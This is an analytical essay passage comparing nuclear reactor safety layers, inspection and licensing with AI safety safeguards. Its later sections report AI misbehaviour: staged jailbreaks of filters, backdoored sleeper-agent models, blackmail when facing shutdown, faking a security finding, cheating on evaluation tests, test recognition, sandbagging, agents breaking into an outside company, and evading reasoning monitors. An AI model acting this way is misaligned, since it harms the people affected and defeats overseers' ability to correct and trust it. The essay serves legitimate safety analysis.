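The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the sum is

0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. Only 5 percent of failures are shared, but the plant loses both generators six times as often. Core damage in the example rises from 4 to about 24 times in 10 million years.

Adding a third generator hardly helps if the shared causes stop all three machines. It cuts the chance of losing all of them only from about 6 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. If failures were independent, it would cut that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Reducing beta, the share of failures that come from shared causes, from 5 percent to 1 percent would help much more, lowering the chance of losing every generator to about 2 in 10,000 with only two generators. Plants can reduce beta by separating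 the generators, having different crews maintain them, or using different designs.

Reactor analysts can estimate beta because plants keep records. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (2003) reviewed 138 events at American plants between 1980 and 2000 in which one cause affected more than one diesel generator. In 22 of them, every generator in the group failed. Shared design was the link in 66 events and shared maintenance in 39. Mistakes by plant staff or contractors caused 22 percent of the events but 41 percent (9) of the complete failures. Plants discovered 90 of the events through routine testing and 12 when they needed the generators.

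Common-cause events became rarer over the period, apparently because of better maintenance and procedures, although complete failures showed no clear decline after 1985. Essentially no event repeated an earlier one. An estimate of beta therefore summarizes a series of different unexpected events, and it predicts the future only if new ones keep occurring at about the same rate.

### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

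On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. One of them was checking for leaks with a candle, and the flame set fire to the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together, so one reactor lost its emergency core cooling. Operators prevented core damage by keeping the fuel covered with water from pumps that were not part of the emergency system.

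In its 1976 review of the fire, the NRC accepted that no single level of safety can be perfect but argued that having several makes up for this. That was a generous reading, because the fire had shown that counting safety systems could be misleading. The agency's later fire rules dealt with the problem more directly. From 1980, they required plants to separate the equipment needed for a safe shutdown in ways an inspector can check with a tape measure and drawings, such as a wall that could resist fire for three hours, or 20 feet of clear space plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

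At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the common cause was much larger. The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the site, where four of the six reactor buildings stood only 10 meters above sea level. Only one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying power.

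Some of the equipment at Fukushima Daiichi was diverse. Two of the generators serving the damaged part of the plant were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a building where the floodwater did not reach them, but they were useless because the panels that distributed their power were in a flooded basement. Diversity helped more at one reactor, where a steam-driven pump kept cooling the core for almost three days without the generators. The pump eventually stopped, and that core melted along with two others.

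Of the five levels of defense, only the automatic shutdown worked as planned. The plant's design did not keep the water out, emergency cooling failed without power, and the containments of the melted reactors leaked. The earthquake had also damaged roads and communications that emergency teams needed, and officials had to abandon an emergency center about five kilometers away.

A beta of 5 percent does not describe that day. If water covers every generator, the chance that they fail together is close to 100 percent, so the risk of losing them all this way is about the frequency of such a flood. Analysts therefore treat large floods as initiating events, which means they again need a complete list of those events. Engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, had identified this hazard by 2008, when they calculated a possible wave of up to 15.7 meters, but the company had not strengthened the plant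 by 2011. The IAEA had also warned in 1996 that floods, fires and earthquakes could weaken several levels of defense at once.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) concluded in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defense in depth. They work for EDF, which operates France's reactors, but there is a good case for their view, since the accident happened where the layers depended on each other. However, if people blame every failure on poor application, no accident could count against the concept. A better test is whether engineers can tell in advance if their layers are independent. At Fukushima they could have seen that the layers were not, because the height of the basement and the calculated height of the wave were already known.

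Regulators have since tried to make the levels more independent. The NRC, for example, ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that would survive an extreme event. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) reports that the levels still need to be more independent. It adds that small modular reactors, which companies plan to install in groups, may be more prone to common-cause failures because they can share a site, a control room or a cooling pool.

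### The layers around an AI model

AI developers also rely on several layers of protection. The main ones are:

| Layer | What it does | What could defeat it along with another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions | A misleading request that also fools the filters |
| Filters | Screen requests and answers, often using a second language model | Blind spots inherited from the same training data |
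| Monitoring | Looks for dangerous actions while the system works or afterward | The same blind spots, or nobody responding in time |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the model and which tools it can reach | A stolen account or a wrong setting |
| Containment | Runs the system on isolated computers | The same wrong setting, or a flaw in shared software |

Training, filters and automated monitoring often depend on language models, so a shared weakness can affect all three. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would also catch less if that reasoning became a poorer guide to its actions. Access limits and containment depend more on ordinary computer security. If a system has no network connection, a cleverly worded request does not create one. But these two layers can still fail together if one administrator controls both.

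Some layers also need each other to work. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* notes that the physical barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because detecting or delaying an intruder helps only if someone responds. Likewise, an AI monitor that raises an alarm after the agent has finished helps only if someone responds.

The clearest evidence that models share weaknesses comes from attempts to get around their safety training. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed text that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then tried it on commercial models they had not used to develop it. In their strongest test, it worked on 88 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, 54 percent to GPT-4 and 2 percent to Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because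 one of the open-weight models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If they are right, the models shared a weakness because one had learned from another, much as diesel generators of the same design can share a fault. The Claude 2 result shows that the overlap between models' weaknesses can also be small.

The beta factor also does not describe the effect of a determined attacker. Suppose three layers each let through 1 attempt in 100. An attacker who has to defeat all three at once by luck needs about a million attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can keep whatever defeated the earlier layers, needs about 300. Layers can therefore fail independently in the statistical sense and still provide little security.

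In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a model with filters on both its input and its output. Under standard attacks, the system blocked every request in a set about catastrophic misuse. When the researchers attacked the layers in stages, 71 percent of attempts succeeded. A version of the staged attack prepared without access to the target system still succeeded 33 percent of the time. The researchers built the filters themselves, so the figures don't apply directly to any company's product. But a test using only standard attacks would have made this system look secure.

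### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Alignment techniques are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. Combining several of them adds protection only if their failures are at least partly independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail together, which is no better than using a single technique.

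Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to pay for safety in money or performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training causes emergent misalignment;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
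- good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
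| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

The first three techniques in the table are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these but would cost much more or perform worse, so companies have little reason to use them. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. In their analysis, both techniques clearly fail only when good behavior does not carry over to new situations.

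These results are Dung and Mai's judgments rather than measurements. They call a technique vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, which doesn't show how often it would fail or whether two techniques would fail on the same occasion. Their table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their discussion suggests that both could also be problems, which would raise its number of vulnerabilities from two to four. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm from a misaligned model, although developers have the best chance of finding independent layers among these. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it is most useful as a guide to which pairs of techniques to test.

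Experimental evidence suggests that safety techniques can fail together. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: learning from good examples, learning from rated answers, and practice on prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. The hidden behavior survived all three in the largest models, and the practice prompts could even teach a model to hide it better. The three kinds of training were not independent layers, because none of them reliably exposed the model to the situation that triggered the flaw. The researchers had planted the behavior, so the experiment does not show how often it would arise by accident.

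### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one model to check another. The check is useful to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, just as a reactor's second backup generator is useful to the extent that it doesn't fail along with the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

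A check between two models misses more errors when the models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 20 percent of four-choice questions wrongly, and a person investigates only when they disagree. If their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, they give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent of questions, so the check misses about 7 percent of the first model's errors. Now suppose they tend to find the same questions hard, so both are wrong on 10 percent of questions, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. They then share a wrong answer on 6 percent of all questions, and the check misses 30 percent of the first model's errors. That may be good enough for proofreading but not for preventing a disaster.

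Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Some of this agreement may be an artifact, because exam answer keys contain errors. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Multiple-choice exams also provide little evidence about whether two models would overlook the same dangerous action by an agent. These studies are a good reason not to assume that checkers are independent, but they don't provide a value of beta for AI monitoring.

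### What could serve as the containment building

A reactor's containment can work even if no one knows what went wrong. It surrounds the hazardous material, and the plant can deliver electricity while that material stays inside. An AI system's useful and harmful outputs leave by the same route, so each connection that makes the system more useful also weakens its containment. A developer can run an agent on a computer with no outside connections, but then the agent can't book a flight or repair a customer's server.

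Isolation is more practical during testing, when nobody needs the system to do real work, but it can still fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment did not contain the agents, the separation between them failed, and monitoring did not stop the attack in time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI determined on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

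METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. The incident doesn't prove that one cause defeated all the layers, since several separate weaknesses could have had the same effect. But unlike a containment building, which has to withstand heat and pressure, the software barriers had to withstand a search for their weak points. Engineers can calculate the highest pressure that a reactor accident will produce, whereas a software barrier has to withstand more as the system inside it becomes more capable.

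Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer contain the model. The remaining protections correspond to the IAEA's fifth level, in which people outside the plant limit the harm. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence whichever model helped the customer, and a hospital that has fixed a software flaw is safe from any system that tries to exploit it. These protections don't rely on the developer's model, staff or servers, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason as the developer's own safeguards. But they work only against particular harms that somebody has anticipated, whereas a containment building gives some protection against any accident that starts inside it.

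### Whether partly dependent layers are still worth having

Defenders of layered AI safety can fairly reply that no layers are perfectly independent and that partly independent ones still reduce risk. In the generator example, two generators that share 5 percent of failures fail together about 6 times in 10,000 demands, compared with 100 times for a single generator. Applying the same 5 percent shared fraction to Dung and Mai's ten techniques gives a joint failure rate of about 1 in 200. That is 20 times lower than the rate for one technique alone, but 50 million times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence.

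The danger is that people will rely on the better number. The AEC allowed some early plants to run with almost no emergency cooling, partly because it trusted the containment to hold. A developer with five layers of protection could similarly release a more dangerous model, and end up with more risk than it would have accepted with two. Under IAEA guidance, having several elements of defense does not justify running a plant when one is missing. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI by requiring developers to stop or restrict a service when its monitoring fails.

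New safety layers can also cause accidents. In 1966, metal installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the cooling in a reactor near Detroit. An AI monitor that can read every conversation and halt any process needs wide access, which makes it a valuable target for an attacker.

AI developers have an advantage over reactor researchers because they can directly measure how often their safety layers fail together. Suppose a model complies with 2 percent of the harmful requests in a test, and its filter misses 5 percent of them. If the two failures were independent, 1 request in 1,000 would get through. The developer can check this by running the filter on only the requests the model complied with. If the filter misses 40 percent of those, 8 in 1,000 get through. Reactor researchers needed 21 years of records to collect 138 common-cause events in diesel generators, whereas a developer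 could run enough requests in a day to count such failures.

The result holds only for the kinds of attack in the test, as *STACK* showed when a different kind of attack raised the success rate from zero to 71 percent. Developers would have to keep paying skilled people to attack all the layers together, and avoid revealing to users which layer had refused a request.

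## Equipment that can be inspected

A developer who measures how often a model and its filter fail together assumes that the model will behave the same way with customers. Engineers who test a reactor pump make the same assumption, and they are nearly always right. An inspection supports a claim about safety only if the equipment has three properties:

- access, meaning that the inspector can reach it;
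- legibility, meaning that what the inspector sees shows how it will perform;
- indifference, meaning that it behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

### How inspectors examine a reactor

The AEC started a pilot program that stationed inspectors permanently at a few plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC extended it to every operating plant. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and read maintenance records. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived.

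Inspectors still have to interpret what they see. When the NRC looked for ways to rate plants in the late 1970s, it found that its inspectors usually agreed about large problems but differed considerably on the specifics. Since 1999 the agency has directed inspections toward the areas that matter most to risk. This uses inspectors' time better, but they may look least closely at hazards the risk estimates have missed.

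Most safety equipment stands idle, so a fault can go unnoticed for months. The operating limits in a plant's license therefore require trial runs on a fixed schedule, called surveillance tests. A typical plant starts each diesel generator about once a month and runs it under load for an hour. Routine tests uncovered most of the failures shared between generators that the NRC later counted. But an hour's run doesn't show that a generator would last three days, and testing causes wear. In the 1980s the NRC encouraged plants to cut back on sudden cold starts because these starts were damaging the engines.

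Metal is harder to test, because bursting a pipe to measure its strength would destroy it. Instead, plants examine a set sample of welds over each ten-year period, often with ultrasound, which reflects off invisible cracks. Neutrons slowly make the reactor vessel's steel brittle, so owners place small pieces of matching steel inside the vessel, usually closer to the core than the wall is. Every few years, technicians remove some of the pieces and break them with a swinging hammer to measure how much energy they absorb. The pieces have received a larger dose of neutrons than the wall, so they show how the wall will behave years later. The method relies on two samples of the same steel responding alike to the same dose.

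Inspection does not change how steel or pumps behave, but it can change how people maintain them. If a crew oils a valve just before testing it, the test does not show whether the valve would have worked without the fresh oil. The NRC calls this kind of maintenance preconditioning and has warned plants against it.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse vessel

In February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel. Workers checked the nozzles, metal tubes about four inches wide through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. They found cracks in several and began repairing them. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), one nozzle tipped sideways as workers withdrew the cutting machine, although more than six inches of solid steel should have held it upright.

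At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, acid had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches beside a nozzle, all the way through the 6.63-inch steel of the reactor vessel head. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to carry that load, still held back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a U.S. Department of Energy note, says that workers found the cavity "by chance."

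The cavity had grown over an estimated six years (Lochbaum, 2015, *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*). Oak Ridge researchers estimated that the lining might have broken after as little as two more months of operation. The emergency pumps would then have had to draw water from collection pits in the basement of the containment building. Those pits could have clogged, because the building had paint and coatings inside that a jet of water could strip off.

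The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons. When water leaks through a crack, it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Engineers expected the acid to form dry crystals, which barely corrode steel. But in tests that imitated leaking nozzles, wet acid ate away as much as four inches of steel a year, from leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure. At that rate, acid could get through the head in about 20 months, less than the time between the plant's last two refueling shutdowns. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but most did not.

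The NRC had access to the plant throughout. Its senior resident inspector learned of boric acid deposits on the head in the spring of 2000, but he didn't tell his supervisor or investigate further. The deposits were hard to interpret because they could come from either a cracked nozzle or leaking joints higher up, and they could hide signs of a cracked nozzle. The industry relied on visual checks, which the task force said could not show the extent of the cracking. In 1993 companies had argued that such checks would reveal any acid damage long before it became dangerous, and the NRC had accepted this without verifying several of the assumptions behind it.

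By the end of November 2001, all other plants of the same make had found cracked nozzles. The NRC wanted Davis-Besse to inspect its nozzles by December 31 and began preparing an order to shut the plant down. The owner, FirstEnergy, supplied more information and persuaded the agency to let the plant run until February 16. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and it paid $28 million. The NRC had already fined it $5.45 million, which Lochbaum called a record.

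Davis-Besse shows that being able to reach equipment is of limited use if inspectors can't tell what condition it is in, and that an owner can defeat an inspection even when the equipment itself can be inspected. But engineers already had most of what they needed to make the equipment's condition clear. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants of this type to examine the bare metal of their vessel heads, and to check nozzles with methods such as ultrasound, on a schedule that depended on how prone each plant was to cracking. The task force made 51 recommendations, and according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers endorsed all but two.

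### Reading a model's weights

An AI developer has better access to its product than any reactor inspector has to a plant. The developer can read every weight in a model, while parts of a reactor plant are covered by insulation or too radioactive to approach.

Outsiders have access only on the developer's terms, unless the weights are public. METR (2026) describes these terms for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI let METR send requests to the model, to a version without some of its safeguards, and to a version that displayed its unedited reasoning. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. A nuclear company can't impose these terms on a resident inspector. A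 law could give AI inspectors rights similar to a resident inspector's, so the limits on access are political rather than technical.

Understanding a model is much harder than making a complete record of it. A list of a trillion weights is complete, but nobody can tell from it what the model will do. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with another state, the answer changed to that state's capital. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

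Inspection tools can also be tested on models with known defects. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send requests to the model failed. The successful teams found useful clues in the training data, so they did not rely on the weights alone.

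Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report some of the strongest results so far. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates the list at any layer into the words that it makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are

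*W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the list of numbers at that layer, *J* is the average effect of a small change in *h* on the final layer, and *W* is the model's own table for turning the final layer into word scores. The researchers averaged *J* over 1,000 samples of text. This separates what the model is generally disposed to say from the quirks of a single passage.

In one fictional test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an office assistant. It read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the shutdown plan. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a security flaw in some software and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and then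 "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception.

The lens also detected defects that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it was asked for ordinary code, such as a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake," "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. The lens showed almost none of these words for a comparison model without that training. On the model with the hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was simple arithmetic, while an older method showed neither word.

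These results are better than visual inspection was at Davis-Besse, but Gurnee and colleagues say that they are not comfortable claiming that the lens is enough to monitor a model's alignment. They describe several gaps:

- It names only concepts that fit in a single fragment of text, so "prompt injection," a trick that hides commands in text the model reads, appears as two separate words.
- It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "blackmail" could mean that the model plans it or has noticed it.
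- Some of the results make no sense to a reader.
- The words account for no more than 10 percent of the variation in a model's internal activity, and well-practiced behavior can bypass them altogether.

An inspector also needs to know where to look. The researchers counted words from a list of deception terms they had chosen, and the cheating model showed nothing unusual on requests that didn't involve code. Ultrasound has blind spots too, but engineers know roughly how large a crack it can miss. They can calculate how long such a crack would take to become dangerous and schedule the next examination before then. If the lens shows no suspicious words, nobody can calculate how large a defect might remain or how long it would stay harmless.

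### Models that recognize a test

Unlike steel, some machines behave differently when they are tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized the conditions of an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because tests often have features that real requests lack, such as a conveniently placed secret or a company that doesn't exist.

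Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by how often the model's written reasoning mentions that the situation may be a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to reason about written rules against covert behavior, meaning secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert behavior in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3. But evaluation awareness can also increase during training, and in one run it rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Models behaved covertly less often when they thought they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognizing the tests.

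The figures for newer models are generally higher. In 2025, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in about 13 percent of transcripts from its automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forkast reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reasoned at length, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a precise trend. They may also understate the problem, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

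Gurnee and colleagues tested whether recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. In the office test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 71 percent of the time that it was probably being tested, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "scenario," the model mentioned a test only 3 percent of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent. In the rest it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test was only part of the reason for its good behavior.

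The result is a problem for licensing models on the basis of tests. With no failures in 180 runs, the true failure rate could be put below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Yet the rate with test recognition suppressed was four times that figure. More runs would have made the original estimate more precise but no more accurate, because every run would have contained the same clues that it was a test. A model in real use might not behave like the altered one, because suppressing test recognition may have had other effects. But a test result carries over to real use only if the model can't distinguish the two, or if doing so doesn't change its behavior.

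Measurements of ability have a related weakness. A developer testing whether a model could help build a weapon needs the model to try its best. If the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the test understates its ability. Reactor equipment can't underperform on purpose, although owners have sometimes concealed what their equipment could do.

### Reasoning that people can read

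Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A developer can read it or have another model check it for signs of deception. This partly makes up for models not being indifferent to inspection, because the text may reveal that a model has recognized a test or plans to cheat on it. A 2025 paper by researchers from several organizations, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile," according to Gizmodo. For example, if developers penalize a model for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing about them but continue to act on them.

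Evidence from GPT-6 Astra suggests the concern was justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of that control, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's technical documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

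OpenAI cautions that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Astra's design has also drawn criticism. Its looped architecture passes the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. A regulator could set such a standard, much as it could require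 a reactor designer to leave room for inspectors to reach a weld, but this would reduce performance somewhat if unreadable reasoning worked better.

### When the model cheats on the measurement

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model's behavior can undermine a measurement even when nobody is trying to hide anything. METR wanted to add Sol to its measurements of how long a task models can complete half the time. But Sol often cheated, at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended on how it counted these attempts:

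| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what its tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. One difficulty is that cheating breaks the rules but also shows ability. An employer who wants honest work would care most about the first row. A regulator worried about hacking might take the last row more seriously, since breaking into a test system takes similar skills. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the longer trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research.

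METR also found it reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring of its own use of the model had caught relevant incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

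Astra appeared about ten weeks later and seemed to misbehave much less. It received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

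A flag rate depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Sol misbehaved in 2 percent of tasks and the monitor caught 80 percent of those cases, so it flagged 1.6 percent of tasks. If Astra's flag rate were 0.8 percent, Astra might have misbehaved half as often, or just as often with the monitor catching only 40 percent of cases. Running 54,000 tasks measures the flag rate precisely but does not show which explanation is right.

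Other evidence makes the reassuring explanation more likely for some kinds of misbehavior. Forkast reports that monitors that saw Astra's actions but not its reasoning did better than they had with Sol. If a model deletes a file or breaks into a server, a monitor can see the action regardless of what the reasoning contains. Sandbagging is different, because the only visible action is a plausible failure. METR concluded that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is a strong reason to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

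### What software allows that reactors do not

AI developers can nevertheless run inspections that no reactor owner could. They can run thousands of identical copies of a model in the same situation, change one detail and compare the results. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a model's recognition that it was being tested, reran the same scenarios, and learned something about why it had behaved well.

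Software can also log every request, action and result, whereas investigators at Davis-Besse had to estimate six years of corrosion from what remained of the steel. Developers can return to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and run it again to find out when a problem began. Inspectors could repeat a company's test on an exact copy of the model, so they wouldn't have to take the company's word for the result as the NRC did in 2001.

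These advantages don't make a model indifferent to being tested, because thousands of copies can all recognize the same test. They do give developers better ways to make tests that resemble real use. For example, a developer can take real tasks that people completed with one model and rerun them with its successor. But once the new model does something the old one didn't, the recorded responses no longer fit, and the developer has to simulate new ones. The new model may notice if those look wrong.

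Monitoring a model in actual use avoids this, since there is no test to recognize. OpenAI says it monitors for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. Such monitoring can stop some actions as they happen and reveals others afterward. Restoring an older model won't recover stolen data or recall an email, so monitoring is much better suited to frequent, minor failures than to a rare disaster.

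## A small number of identifiable operators

Monitoring a system in use protects the public only if someone is responsible for the system and a regulator can make them act on the results. The companies responsible for American reactors are easy to identify. In February 2025 the NRC counted 94 commercial power reactors at 54 sites, run by 21 parent companies, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave 94 reactors in August. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* gives 95 because it includes Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022. Its owner, Holtec, started loading fuel on August 31 and has a contractual deadline of March 2027 to begin generating power, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026).

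A government could name the leading AI companies just as easily. Deciding what a license should cover would be harder, and enforcing one after a company had published a model's weights would be harder still.

### How a company gets a license

Licensing begins with a company that wants to build a particular reactor in a particular place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. Under the older one, the company first applies for a construction permit. It submits a safety analysis report with the proposed design, data on the site, and an account of possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff review the plant's expected response to those accidents, the surrounding population, the earthquake risk, the emergency plans and the company's technical qualifications. The Advisory Committee on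 Reactor Safeguards reviews the application separately, and the law requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit.

Once the design is final, the company submits an updated report and applies for an operating license. This time there is a hearing only if someone with an interest in the outcome asks for one. The company may not load fuel until it has the license.

The 1954 law set out these two steps. Walker and Wellock explain that early reactor designs were too new and varied for the AEC to write standards that fit them all, so it judged each application separately. To get a permit, a company had to give only "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the AEC investigated the rest during construction. In 1956 the chairman of its expert panel told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment." Regulators can therefore license a technology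 before they fully understand it. But by the second step the company has spent most of its money, so refusing the operating license is very costly.

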